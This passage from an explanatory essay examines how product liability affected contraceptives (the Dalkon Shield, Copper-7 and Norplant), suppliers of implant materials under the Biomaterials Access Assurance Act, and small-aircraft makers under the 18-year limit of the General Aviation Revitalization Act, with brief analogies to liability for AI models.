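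*Practical Advice for Emergency IUD Contraception in Young Women* reports that later World Health Organization investigations found the added risk of pelvic infection was limited to the first 20 days after insertion. The likely cause is the procedure, which can push bacteria already present into the womb.

Some reviewers still list IUDs as an established risk factor for pelvic inflammatory disease. *Inducing factors and complication risks of pelvic inflammatory disease* cites a Turkish hospital study in which 29.3% of patients with the disease had an IUD, compared with 12.2% of healthy women. That comparison may mislead, because women with an IUD have less reason to use condoms, which protect against the infections that usually cause the disease. The risk from a copper device seems to be small, concentrated in the first weeks after insertion, and far below the Shield's.

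### Sharing a reputation

Kerger and colleagues, who work at consulting firms, call the damage to other IUDs a "spillover effect". Law doubts that the Shield should have frightened responsible manufacturers, because Robins, unlike them, was guilty of wilful fraud. But patients and insurers could not easily tell responsible manufacturers from irresponsible ones, and their suspicion raised several terms in the formula for expected liability.

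The most direct effect was an increase in claims. Pelvic infection and infertility are also common among women who have never had an IUD. After years of news about the Shield, a woman with a Copper-7 who became infertile was more likely to blame the device, and she could easily find a lawyer who already knew the subject.

Insurers had to consider whether the Copper-7 might lead to losses like those on the Dalkon Shield. Even a small suspicion that it would could make it uninsurable, as a rough calculation shows. Searle estimated that about a million of its devices were in use and that each lasted about three years, which implies sales of about 330,000 a year at about $33 each. If an insurer saw a one-in-twenty chance of losses like the Shield's, at $800 per user, the expected cost would be $40 a device, which is more than the price even before ordinary claims. The one-in-twenty figure is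 invented, but Searle had no quick way to prove that the real chance was much lower.

Juries seem to have distinguished between the Copper-7 and the Dalkon Shield better than the public did. Searle won about four fifths of its trials, while by late 1984 juries had ordered Robins to pay more than $17 million in punitive damages. Searle's victories did little to keep the Copper-7 on sale, because insurance had become unavailable before most of the verdicts came in.

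### Norplant

Norplant consisted of six matchstick-sized silicone capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of the arm, where they released a contraceptive hormone for five years. The FDA approved it in December 1990 after large trials, and Wyeth-Ayerst sold it to about a million American women. By late 1995, about 12,800 plaintiffs had joined more than 500 lawsuits, most of them in Texas.

The Norplant suits followed the pattern of earlier litigation over silicone breast implants, and some of the same lawyers brought them. Plaintiffs alleged that the silicone caused immune disorders, although Norplant contained 0.75 grams of it and a typical breast implant at least 250 grams. Others complained of irregular bleeding, weight gain or painful removals. These problems were real, but the label disclosed them, and the Institute of Medicine found that removal difficulties were no more frequent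 than the label indicated. In 1995 the FDA reaffirmed that it had no reason to doubt the product's safety.

Wyeth-Ayerst kept winning in court over Norplant. In 1997 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the first five test cases, ruling that the company had adequately warned doctors. But sales had already fallen from 800 a day in 1993 to 60 a day in 1995. In 1999 the company's parent offered about $1,500 each to some 36,000 women, up to $54 million in total. The company stopped shipments in 2000 because of doubts about the strength of some batches, and announced in 2002 that Norplant would not return, citing a shortage of components.

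As with LYMErix, the lawsuits probably hurt Norplant more by frightening customers than through damages. Court orders also caused mistrust. Some judges had ordered women convicted of child abuse or drug use to accept Norplant, and although higher courts reversed these orders, many people came to see it as a way to control poor women. Many women without public insurance also couldn't afford Norplant, because they had to pay for it all at once.

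### A defence for approved contraceptives

The first reform after the Shield came in 1976, when Congress required manufacturers to obtain approval for new medical devices before selling them. This addressed the gap that Robins had exploited but did not help the makers of copper IUDs, who already had approval.

*Developing New Contraceptives*, a 1990 report by a joint committee of the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine, noted that every contraceptive method then available had led to lawsuits, and that IUD litigation had produced "massive liability for one product" but limited recoveries against the rest. It recommended a federal law to protect any contraceptive that met all FDA requirements from claims over its design or warnings. A company would lose the protection if it hid dangers from the FDA, or knew or should have known of studies showing an increased risk of harm.

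Such a rule would have separated the two products fairly well, and proposals to sort dangerous from harmless AI models have the same aim. Robins could not have used the rule because it had never obtained approval. Searle could have used it, although plaintiffs like Kociemba would have argued that the company should have known about infection sooner. Litigating that exception would also have cost money. Opponents objected that the rule would protect careless companies at the expense of people they had injured.

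Congress did not enact it. In 1995 the House passed a weaker version that would have barred only punitive damages for FDA-approved drugs and devices. That would have removed $7 million of Kociemba's $8.75 million but would not have reduced Searle's defence costs. The Senate's bill omitted even this provision, and President Clinton vetoed the compromise bill in 1996.

### Why companies stopped looking for new contraceptives

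Nine large American drug companies had taken up contraceptive research by the early 1970s, and seven later gave it up. Liability explains this less well than it explains the withdrawal of the Copper-7. Companies began leaving in the late 1970s, before most of the suits against Searle, and they had several other reasons to leave.

The cost of testing was one factor. Until 1987 the FDA required seven-year studies in beagles and ten-year studies in monkeys for hormonal contraceptives, far more than it required for other drugs. Many scientists considered the beagle unsuitable because it is prone to breast tumours. The committee's chapter *Regulation and Contraceptive Development* (1990) cites an estimate that bringing any new drug to market cost $54 million in 1976 and $125 million in 1986. It also reports that the FDA received little credit for approving a contraceptive and faced hostile questions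 in Congress if one proved even slightly risky. Opponents of abortion and some women's groups added to the pressure, for opposite reasons.

The contraceptive pill is the best evidence that profit margins mattered. In the 1980s it attracted more lawsuits each year than any other drug, yet companies kept selling it. Women buy the pill every month, whereas a Copper-7 lasted about three years, so pill sales could cover legal costs that IUD sales could not. Even where lawsuits are rare, companies have less incentive to research long-lasting contraceptives, because they earn their money in a single sale and must compete with cheap methods that already work.

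## Raw materials for medical implants

Companies that make pacemakers, artificial joints and heart valves buy plastics and silicones from large chemical companies, which sell far more of the same materials to makers of cars, textiles and electrical goods. Around 1990, patients whose implants had failed began to sue these suppliers as well as the companies that designed the devices. Within a few years, DuPont, Dow Chemical, Dow Corning and others stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The suppliers lost almost no business by leaving, and any harm fell on patients and on the device makers they had supplied.

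### A few cents of Teflon

Surgeons sometimes replace the worn surface of the temporomandibular joint (TMJ), the hinge of the jaw, with an implant. In 1968 Charles Homsy, a former DuPont research engineer according to the appeal ruling *Rynders v. Ei Du Pont De Nemours & Company*, invented Proplast, a spongy material made from Teflon, carbon and solvents. His company, Vitek, moulded it into jaw implants and covered one side with Teflon film to protect it from wear.

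According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2007), the FDA allowed the implant onto the market in 1983 as "substantially equivalent" to one sold before 1976, a route that required no evidence of safety or effectiveness. The film then wore away inside patients' jaws. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the implants crumbled into microscopic grains, and that the body's attempt to engulf the grains caused inflammation that could continue after a surgeon removed the implant. Patients suffered chronic pain and bone loss. Vitek had distributed about 26,000 implants, according to the FDA's *Recall of Jaw Implant* (1991), and Homsy estimated that surgeons had used 10,000.

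Vitek, the company responsible for the design, could not pay for these injuries. It filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had made the Teflon. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont eventually won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported a $468,000 award to an Oregon patient, Judy Hoyt, but an appeals court later ruled for DuPont.

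Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so all 26,000 would have brought in $1,300. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill to protect suppliers, puts the sales even lower, at under $100, and the legal costs at "several million dollars". If the $40 million figure is right, DuPont spent about $1,500 on its defence for every implant Vitek distributed, and Vitek sold the implants for as little as $50 each. Even a $5 million defence would have cost about $190 per implant. DuPont's chance of having to pay a claim (w in the formula for expected liability) was close to zero, but its defence alone cost thousands of times its revenue from the material.

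### What DuPont knew

DuPont had reason to suspect that Teflon was a poor material for a jaw joint. In 1967 it told the Houston hospital where Homsy worked that it did not make Teflon for medical use, and cited published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. Homsy replied that later research had solved the problem. DuPont agreed to sell the material after the hospital signed a statement that it would rely on its own medical and legal judgment. Vitek signed a similar statement in 1977, and DuPont kept supplying it until November 1989.

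A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in about 280 consolidated cases. Judge Bowman (1996) wrote in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* that the defect was in Vitek's decision to use Teflon in a jaw implant, because Teflon itself has many safe uses. Under the doctrine he applied, a supplier of a safe, general-purpose material has no duty to warn users of another company's finished product. Otherwise, every supplier would need an expert in each of its customers' businesses.

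Judge Heaney dissented. He accepted that a supplier should not have to research every use of its material, but argued that DuPont already knew how Vitek would use Teflon and what might happen. A chemist who had worked for DuPont for more than 30 years had testified that any Teflon will fragment under constant pressure from sharp edges. Heaney would have let a jury decide what the company knew and whether it should have stopped selling to Vitek.

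His argument is persuasive for this implant, because refusing one customer would have cost DuPont very little money and might have spared thousands of people a harmful operation. It is harder to apply to a whole industry. A company that supplies hundreds of device makers may hold worrying studies about many of its materials, and it cannot easily tell which studies a jury will later treat as proof that it knew of a danger. The company's safest response is to refuse all of those customers, including the ones whose implants work well.

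### Silicone breast implants

The second wave of lawsuits concerned silicone breast implants. Women reported sore joints and pain throughout the body, which they blamed on silicone that had leaked from the implants. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. Claimants also sued its parent companies, Dow Chemical and Corning, and other silicone suppliers, including General Electric and Union Carbide.

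Congress asked for an independent review of the science. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) found that women with the implants were no more likely than other women to develop cancer or several other major diseases (CancerNetwork, *IOM finds no link between silicone implants and cancer*). The committee examined population studies of connective tissue diseases such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. It gave little weight to individual case reports because, as with Bendectin, they could not show whether the product had caused the illness.

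The same review found that the implants often caused local problems, including pain, infection and disfigurement, some of which required further surgery. Zuckerman and Lieberman (2005), in *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say About the Safety*, complain that the public paid little attention to this finding. They also note that the committee did no new research and relied on 17 existing studies of connective tissue disease. Such studies can miss a small risk, but they make it unlikely that silicone caused the widespread illness that many lawsuits alleged. The review appeared seven years after the first large silicone suppliers withdrew.

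### The suppliers leave

Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. On 15 January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that it could no longer justify unrestricted sales to implant makers because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with them. The company said it would phase out sales for permanent implants by the end of January 1994 and sell materials for temporary implants only under restrictive contracts. Its policy for other medical devices did not change.

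Other suppliers followed. In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. The association had an interest in that result because it wanted a law to protect suppliers, but the withdrawals support it. The suppliers that withdrew had sold to the medical industry for about 30 years and changed their policy soon after the lawsuits began. Unlike sales of IUDs, their sales had not been falling, and no better rival had appeared.

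Suppliers also had very little to lose by withdrawing. According to the House Judiciary Committee, makers of permanent implants used 0.002% as much polyester yarn as other industries did, and 0.3% as much Teflon fibre. Such a supplier earns almost nothing from each implant and has no control over its design, yet it may be the only defendant with enough money to be worth suing. Galasso and Luo traced 485 jaw-implant suits involving DuPont, and in 44% of them the claimants did not name Vitek because it was bankrupt.

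A supplier could in theory stay and charge more. Galasso and Luo model a company that sells a material to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. Buyers in the small market would pay anything from 0 to 1 for a unit, so at price p a share 1 − p of them buy it. If the supplier expects to lose l on each unit through liability, it chooses p to maximise

(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2. As l rises, the price rises and fewer device makers can afford the material. Once l reaches 1, the most any buyer would pay, no price is profitable. The supplier then leaves the small market and keeps selling to the large one.

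Vitek's $50 implant fits this model well, but a pacemaker is worth far more than $1,500 to the person who needs it, and its maker might have paid a great deal for a few cents' worth of plastic. Some suppliers kept selling on the condition that device makers promise to cover their legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so. For many others, the profit was too small to justify negotiating a special contract with each customer. It was also hard to charge device makers a separate price, because they could buy standard plastics through wholesalers. And a promise to cover legal costs would not protect a supplier if the device maker went bankrupt, as Vitek had.

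Opponents of the bill to protect suppliers denied that there was a shortage. In a dissent attached to the House committee's report, they noted that a 1997 register still listed several manufacturers for almost every permanent implant said to be at risk. That is good evidence that patients could still get existing devices. But device makers had been stockpiling materials, and one company president asked at a 1994 Senate hearing how she could spare supplies for research when surgeons needed them to save lives. If her company was typical, a shortage would hold back the development of new devices before it affected the supply of existing ones.

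### Fewer new implants

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, looked for this damage in patent records. They treat Vitek's 1990 bankruptcy as a sudden increase in suppliers' risk. Claimants filed one jaw-implant case involving DuPont in 1987, one in 1988, and 17 in 1989. From 1990 to 1994 the number rose from 55 to 135 a year. A DuPont lawyer told the researchers that neither suppliers nor device makers had expected mass litigation against a raw-material supplier.

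The data cover 46,645 American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. The patent office sorts these into 2,696 narrow subclasses, such as artificial vocal cords or orthopaedic bandages for fingers. To identify implants, Galasso and Luo searched the text of each patent for words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis" together with the names of implanted devices. They counted a subclass as treated if at least 80% of its patents were for implants, which was true of about a tenth of subclasses, and used the rest as controls. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged inventors, so the results concern implants that were not at the centre of the litigation.

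Their difference-in-differences model has the form

patents = subclass effect + year effect + β × (implant subclass in 1990 or later)

The subclass effect accounts for some fields producing more patents than others every year, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all medical devices. β is then the extra change in implant patenting from 1990 onwards. In the 2019 working paper, β is −0.56 patents per subclass a year. The model predicts that an implant subclass would have averaged 1.54 patents a year without the shock, so the shortfall is 36%.

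The averages in the working paper imply that implant patenting rose from about 0.65 patents per subclass a year before 1990 to 0.98 afterwards, while patenting in other device subclasses rose from about 1.2 to 2.06. The 36% figure is the shortfall from the level implant subclasses would have reached if they had gained as many patents as the others. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the shortfall is nearer 15%. Galasso and Luo also ran models based on proportional changes and still found a relative decline, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

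They repeated the comparison in several ways to test other explanations.

| Comparison | Change in implant patents per subclass a year | Concern it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Implants against other devices | −0.56 | Main estimate |
| Same, without firms that patent in both groups | −0.46 | Firms moved researchers from implants to other devices |
| Implants against drugs with similar earlier trends | −0.64 | The lawsuits also affected the other devices |
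| Same as main estimate, without pacemakers and heart valves | −1.01 | A few unusual fields produced the result |
| Implant patents by US firms, relative to foreign firms | −0.34 | Demand for implants fell everywhere |

Before 1990, the treated and control groups followed similar trends, which makes it less likely that implants were already in decline. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations compared with other procedures.

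The comparison with foreign firms is the most informative because it helps separate the effect of a materials shortage from that of a general fear of implants. Foreign firms selling in the United States faced the same patients and courts as American ones, but they could more easily buy materials abroad. Their implant patenting fell by only about 0.1 patents per subclass a year. The comparison is imperfect because a foreign firm may sell less in the United States and so have less to fear from American juries.

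The timing fits a shortage less well. Implant patenting was already significantly lower in 1990, but Dow did not leave until 1992, and DuPont announced its phase-out in 1993. The materials were still on sale in 1990, and inventors do their research before they apply for a patent, so a shortage cannot explain that year's shortfall. Device makers may have expected supply problems or feared being sued themselves. The later figures fit a shortage better. As more suppliers withdrew, the shortfall grew to about 0.9 patents per subclass by 1995, four times its size in 1990.

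Galasso and Luo ran a similar test on the suppliers' own inventions. They compared patents for the polymers used in implants with other chemical patents and found no significant change, even at DuPont. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall, but the result makes sense for companies that earned nearly all their money outside the implant market. The loss of innovation appeared among the suppliers' customers, even though the lawsuits targeted the suppliers.

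### How much the missing patents matter

Many patented inventions never reach a patient, and companies can change how readily they apply for patents without changing how much research they do. The working paper therefore also examines applications to the FDA for devices in the agency's highest risk class. In the paper's preferred estimate, applications for implants fell by about half relative to those for other devices, so the decline affected products as well as patents. However, Galasso and Luo (2026) find in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits against device makers reduce new products but not patents, so the two measures can diverge.

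A count of patents also does not distinguish a better heart valve from another harmful device like the Vitek implant. Citations by later patents are a rough guide to an invention's importance, and the fall was significant among the most-cited fifth of patents as well as the least-cited, so some valuable work was probably lost. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year, based on what hospitals and patients gained from an extra choice of device in later years. They warn against giving these figures much weight, because they do not fully subtract the injuries that the missing devices might have caused.

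The results also do not show that liability usually discourages invention. Two earlier studies, one of them by Galasso and Luo, found that higher liability was associated on average with more research or more patents, because it also gives companies a reason to invent safer products. A plastics supplier cannot respond that way when it neither designs the implant nor knows how the customer will process the material, so the easiest way for it to reduce its risk is to stop selling.

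### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress had included protection for suppliers in the broader product liability bill that President Clinton vetoed in 1996. In 1998 he signed a separate law, the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*. It covers companies that supply raw materials or component parts for implants, if the materials also have other uses. The law defines an implant mainly as a device meant to stay in the body for at least 30 days.

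A supplier that a patient sues can ask the court to dismiss it from the case at the start. The judge decides from the written claims and sworn statements. Until then, the patient generally cannot demand the supplier's documents or question its staff, which is often the most expensive part of a lawsuit. The patient must also sue the implant's manufacturer, unless the law or the manufacturer's location prevents it. A supplier stays in the case if it falls under one of three exceptions:

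- It made the implant, meaning that it registered with the FDA as the manufacturer and listed the device, or should have done so.
- It sold the implant itself after the manufacturer's first sale.
- Its material did not match the contract or the agreed specifications, and this caused the injury.

A supplier can also be liable if it is under common ownership with the maker or seller and that company lacks the money to pay, so a corporation cannot avoid liability by putting its implant business into a subsidiary with no assets. Congress excluded claims over the silicone in gel-filled breast implants from the Act, so suppliers got no protection in the largest of the disputes that had led to it.

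Within 90 days of a final judgment against the manufacturer, the manufacturer or the patient can ask the court to bring a dismissed supplier back into the case. Before agreeing, the judge must find, from the evidence at trial, that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the injury. A patient must also show that the other defendants are unlikely to pay the full damages.

The House committee had found no case in which a supplier was held liable at final judgment. The Act therefore did little to change who won, and mainly reduced D, the cost of defending a claim. The Act resembles the screening of experts after the Bendectin cases, but it works earlier and costs less, because the judge only has to establish the supplier's role and not weigh the science.

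Opponents in Congress objected that the Act would protect even a supplier that knew its material would injure people. They also argued that patients who could not see a supplier's documents before trial might never find evidence of its negligence. The provision for bringing a supplier back into the lawsuit only partly solves this problem, because it depends on a judgment against the manufacturer. A patient may be unable to get that judgment when the manufacturer is bankrupt, as Vitek was, which is when the patient most needs another defendant. The rule works best when the device maker is solvent or well insured, but the Act does not require it to be either.

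### Supply and innovation after 1998

Implant patenting by American firms began to recover soon after the Act. Four or five years later it had returned to its pre-1990 level relative to patenting of other devices. It did not rise above that level to make up for the earlier decline, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions rather than postponed them.

The Act may have contributed to the recovery, but Galasso and Luo do not claim to have measured its effect. Device makers had spent the 1990s finding substitute materials and offering suppliers better contracts, and both would have helped without a new law. The statistical evidence for the recovery is also weaker than the evidence for the decline. A rise in patents does not establish that DuPont or Dow resumed sales, since inventors could have been using other suppliers. In 2016 the trade writer Len Czuba titled an article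 on plastics for long-term implants *Playing Hard-To-Get*, which suggests that these materials were still difficult to obtain.

The courts seem to have applied the Act as Congress intended. By Czuba's count, suppliers had tested it in court five times in 18 years, and a lawyer he quoted said they had won each time. Campillo and Costello (2000) describe an early case suggesting that an implant maker can also invoke the Act on its supplier's behalf. There may have been so few cases because lawyers expected to lose and stopped suing suppliers, or because few suppliers had gone back to selling materials for implants.

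Galasso and Luo expect similar withdrawals when a large company sells a general-purpose input to many small firms that could go bankrupt, and nobody can predict the injuries well enough to write a contract about them. They name artificial intelligence and robotics as possible examples. Strict safety regulation can reduce the uncertainty, but it often comes years after a new technology. The FDA let Vitek's jaw implants onto the market in 1983 but did not require makers of jaw implants to prove that their products were safe and effective until 1998, the year of the Act.

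## Small aircraft and the 18-year limit on lawsuits

American companies shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many of them over planes they had sold decades earlier, and in August 1994 Congress barred most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Output tripled in the next six years but never came close to its old level. Unlike Bendectin, small aircraft undoubtedly kill people, several hundred a year in the United States. The argument is over how many of those deaths the manufacturers could have prevented.

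### How far production fell

General aviation is all civil flying outside the airlines. Most of its aircraft are propeller planes with a single piston engine, which people use for pleasure, business trips and flying lessons. Cessna, Piper and Beech were the major American makers of these planes. Published accounts disagree about output between the peak and the low, so the figures below come from *Shipments of Complete U.S. Aircraft, 1971-2007*, a table based on government and trade association data.

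| Year | Aircraft shipped | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 | Peak year |
| 1979 | 17,048 | |
| 1980 | 11,877 | Short recession |
| 1981 | 9,457 | Deep recession begins |
| 1982 | 4,266 | Recession continues |
| 1983 | 2,691 | |
| 1984 | 2,431 | |
| 1985 | 2,029 | |
| 1986 | 1,495 | Cessna stops making piston planes |
| 1987 | 1,085 | Piper has no outside liability insurance |
| 1988 | 1,212 | |
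| 1989 | 1,535 | |
| 1990 | 1,144 | Another recession begins |
| 1991 | 1,021 | Piper files for bankruptcy |
| 1992 | 941 | |
| 1993 | 964 | |
| 1994 | 928 | Congress limits lawsuits |

The value of shipments rose over the same period, from $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion. After inflation it fell, but by far less than the 95% drop in the number of aircraft shipped. The average aircraft sold for about $100,000 in 1978 and $2.5 million in 1994, because business jets had come to dominate sales. Peterman (1994), in *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, puts piston output at 10,000 to 15,000 planes a year in the late 1970s and barely 500 by the time he wrote. The collapse was mostly in cheap planes, for which a given liability cost per plane is the largest share of the price.

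### Every plane still flying

Small planes last for decades. The average one in service was about 27 years old, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). Before 1994, federal law set no limit on how long a manufacturer remained liable for a plane, so a crash could lead to a suit no matter how old the plane was. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) mentions a suit against Cessna over a 47-year-old airplane.

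An industry study that GAO cites put the cost of claims and legal defence at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Much of this was spent defending cases that manufacturers won. Beech studied 203 crashes over four years, none of which federal investigators had attributed to a defect in design or manufacture. The company won most of the resulting cases but spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim, and more than $100 million in all. Those totals imply about one claim per crash, while only about a third of accidents across the industry led to suits, so Beech probably chose crashes that had led to suits.

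Insurers became less willing to cover aircraft manufacturers. One underwriter at Lloyd's of London said his market would insure aviation but "not the risks of the American legal system". By 1987 Piper was carrying all of its own liability. Cessna bore the first $50 million of its losses each year, and Beech the first $100 million.

Cessna stopped making piston planes in 1986, but over the next eight years it spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits. It had to pay for suits over old planes whether or not it built new ones, so those suits were a reason to stop only insofar as they drained its cash or indicated how much lawsuits over a new plane might cost it in the next 30 or 40 years.

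### Most of the fall came first

Companies shipped 2,691 aircraft in 1983, so about 90% of the fall in shipments had happened three years before Cessna closed its piston lines. The two steepest drops, of more than 5,000 aircraft each, came in 1980 and 1982, both recession years. Record interest rates in the early 1980s made it more expensive to borrow to buy a plane, and fuel prices had risen.

The manufacturers had also filled the market. They shipped about 138,000 aircraft between 1971 and 1980, and in 1984 the whole fixed-wing fleet was about 200,000. If a plane lasts 30 years, a fleet of that size needs roughly 6,700 replacements a year, and fewer while most of the planes are still new. Output of 17,000 a year could continue only if the fleet kept growing quickly. Instead, interest in flying declined, and the number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994.

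Lawsuits may also have contributed to the early fall in sales. One large manufacturer faced about 900 open suits in the early 1980s. But GAO gives industry costs only for 1976 and 1986, so its figures don't show how much liability added to prices when sales fell fastest. Rodriguez dates a nearly identical rise in costs to 1978–92. If he is right, liability explains even less of the collapse.

Liability better explains the decline after 1983. The economy was growing strongly again, yet shipments fell another 60% by 1987 and stayed near 1,000 a year. The average price of a new single-engine piston plane rose from just over $25,000 in 1975 to nearly $112,000 in 1990, more than doubling after inflation. The six aviation experts GAO consulted rated the price of new aircraft as the biggest cause of the decline. Some buyers still wanted new planes, and from 1989 to 1992 Americans registered more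 single-engine planes built from kits than planes from the established factories.

Other changes happened during these years. In 1986 Congress repealed a tax credit that had made aircraft cheaper for businesses, and plenty of good used planes were still for sale.

Falling sales also inflated the best-known figure in the debate. In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper said that liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for every aircraft they built. Dividing the industry's total costs by its shipments can produce such a number, which grows as shipments fall if costs stay the same.

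| | 1976 | 1986 | 1986 costs at 1976 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and defence | $24 million | $210 million | $210 million |
| Aircraft shipped | 15,451 | 1,495 | 15,451 |
| Cost per aircraft | $1,600 | $140,000 | $14,000 |

The total bill rose about ninefold, but the cost per aircraft rose about ninetyfold because it was spread over far fewer new planes. The totals include makers of engines and parts, which is partly why the 1986 figure is higher than the three companies' own. Lawsuits cannot have accounted for $100,000 of the price of a $112,000 plane. *The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (Stolzer, 1998) quotes a more believable estimate that liability insurance added 30% to the cost of a typical training plane, which is still a heavy burden.

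In 1994 Cessna's chairman, Russell Meyer, called unlimited exposure to lawsuits "the sole reason" that the company had closed its single-engine lines and kept them closed. Recession and a glut of planes had already destroyed most of the market, so lawsuits were not the sole reason for the industry's decline. Meyer's explanation is more plausible for Cessna's own decision, because each sale in the small market that remained would add another plane that people could sue over for decades.

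### What caused the crashes

General aviation was getting safer while the lawsuits multiplied. GAO reports that its accident rate fell from 10.4 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to 7.1 in 1998. The rate was still about 24 times that of airline travel.

Most crashes involved a mistake by the pilot. GAO analysed federal accident records for 1994–98 and found pilot error in 80% of fatal accidents and 72% of the rest. Mechanical failure accounted for 13% of fatal accidents and 25% of the others. Some mechanical failures are not the manufacturer's fault either, because parts wear out and mechanics make mistakes.

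These percentages are an uncertain measure of the harm caused by bad design, because GAO counted only the first cause when investigators listed several. A pilot may lose control because a seat slides or a switch is in a confusing place, but if the accident report lists the loss of control first, the accident counts as pilot error. If manufacturers were to blame for 13% of deaths, they were to blame for about 90 in 1993. The true number could be higher or lower, but it was probably not close to zero.

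Peterman, whose chapter presents the manufacturers' side, doubts that lawsuits made flying much safer. He concedes that they made engineers pay more attention to how parts fail and whether people can survive a crash. But he describes companies destroying old records and removing useful advice from pilots' manuals. Some manuals had explained how a pilot without instrument training could keep control after accidentally flying into cloud. Manufacturers removed this advice because lawyers argued that it encouraged such pilots to fly in bad weather.

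Another company moved its landing gear and flap controls to the positions that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended, and then faced a claim that the new layout had confused a pilot. For one line of engines, outside legal costs and losses averaged 51% of the company's engineering spending between 1982 and 1992. Peterman does not name the companies, so nobody can check his examples, but they describe a system in which taking more care did not reliably reduce a company's liability costs.

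### The General Aviation Revitalization Act

Congress responded with a statute of repose, a law that bars suits once a fixed number of years has passed since a product was first sold or delivered. Unlike an ordinary time limit, which starts when someone is injured or discovers the injury, it can end a claim before the accident happens. Supporters of such laws reason that a serious defect should have appeared during years of use. By 1997 many states had them for products, often with limits of 8 to 15 years, and almost all had them for buildings. Legislators could write a similar limit for claims over old AI models.

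The Senate passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act by 91 votes to 8, and President Clinton signed it on 17 August 1994. The House had wanted limits of 15 years for piston planes, 18 for turboprops and 22 for jets, but the final version set 18 years for all of them. The Act covers aircraft that the FAA has certified with fewer than 20 seats, including helicopters, unless they were carrying passengers on a scheduled service when they crashed.

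The 18 years start when the manufacturer delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or to a dealer. A new part has its own 18 years from the day a mechanic finishes installing it. Suppose a plane left the factory in 1975 and received a new carburettor in 1990. If it crashed in 2000, the victims could not sue over the original wing or engine, but they could sue the carburettor's maker if the carburettor had caused the crash. The limit would protect that maker from 2008.

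The Act has four exceptions. A claim can go ahead despite the aircraft's age if:

- the manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld safety information it had to provide, and the deception was connected to the injury;
- the victim was a passenger travelling for medical or other emergency treatment;
- the victim was not aboard the aircraft;
- the manufacturer had given a written warranty that covers the claim.

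The Act overrides state laws that would allow a later suit, but it left alone any case already in court when it passed.

The 18-year limit applied to about 65% of general aviation aircraft on the day the Act took effect, and to about 85% a decade later. In the formula for expected liability, the Act lowers the number of claims per unit (s). It also makes many of the remaining claims cheap to defend, because a judge can often decide them from the delivery date alone. A manufacturer of a new plane still faces 18 years of ordinary liability, and the later claims that the Act removes count for less when the manufacturer decides whether to build. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar of claims 19 years away costs about 40 cents today.

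### A partial recovery

Cessna reopened its single-engine lines in 1996 and had shipped 3,000 planes from them by 2001. Piper emerged from bankruptcy as New Piper in 1995, and Beech increased production. Total shipments reached 2,802 in 2000, three times the 1994 figure. The manufacturer that had once been defending about 900 suits had about 80 open in 2001.

GAO's panel of six experts rated the Act as the most important reason for the recovery in manufacturing, though the panel included an official from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), which had an obvious interest in that answer. The panel also credited the strong economy and fractional ownership, in which several customers buy shares in one aircraft. Fractional ownership cannot explain the return of cheap planes, because it mainly involved business jets. Cessna's reopened lines account for roughly half of the increase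 in all shipments over the 1994 level, and the company had said before the Act passed that lawsuits were keeping them closed. This is good evidence that liability was blocking some production, though Cessna might have been slower to return during a recession.

The average price of a new piston plane rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, an increase of 25% after inflation. Manufacturers said they were selling more advanced aircraft. That may be true on average, but it is a poor explanation for the price of the Cessna 172, which returned almost unchanged. In 1997 a Cessna vice president told a Senate committee that the company's liability insurance had not become cheaper. Public Citizen, a consumer group, concluded that buyers had received none of the promised savings. By contrast, the pre-tax price of Lederle's whooping cough vaccine fell sharply once lawsuits declined.

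The recovery also stopped early. Shipments reached 3,271 in 2007, and GAMA's *General Aviation Aircraft Shipment Report* (2026) counts 2,316 airplanes made in the United States in 2025, including 1,290 with piston engines. The 2025 total is 13% of the 1978 total and lower than the total for 2000. Worldwide deliveries of piston planes fell another 3.1% in the first half of 2026, according to GAMA (2026). If liability had caused most of the collapse, more than 30 years of protection should have brought back a larger share of the industry.

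More than half of the American piston planes in 2025 came from Cirrus, which delivered its first SR20 in 1999. Cirrus had no older fleet to defend in court, and the Act could not protect it from lawsuits over its first SR20s until 2017. Cessna, which the Act had helped return to the market, delivered 311 piston planes in 2025.

### Did owners become more careful?

Both the manufacturer and the owner of a plane can reduce the chance of a crash. If the owner expects the manufacturer to pay part of the loss, the owner has less reason to take precautions, a problem economists call moral hazard. An owner who thinks only of money will pay for a precaution when

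(1 − m) × H × r > c

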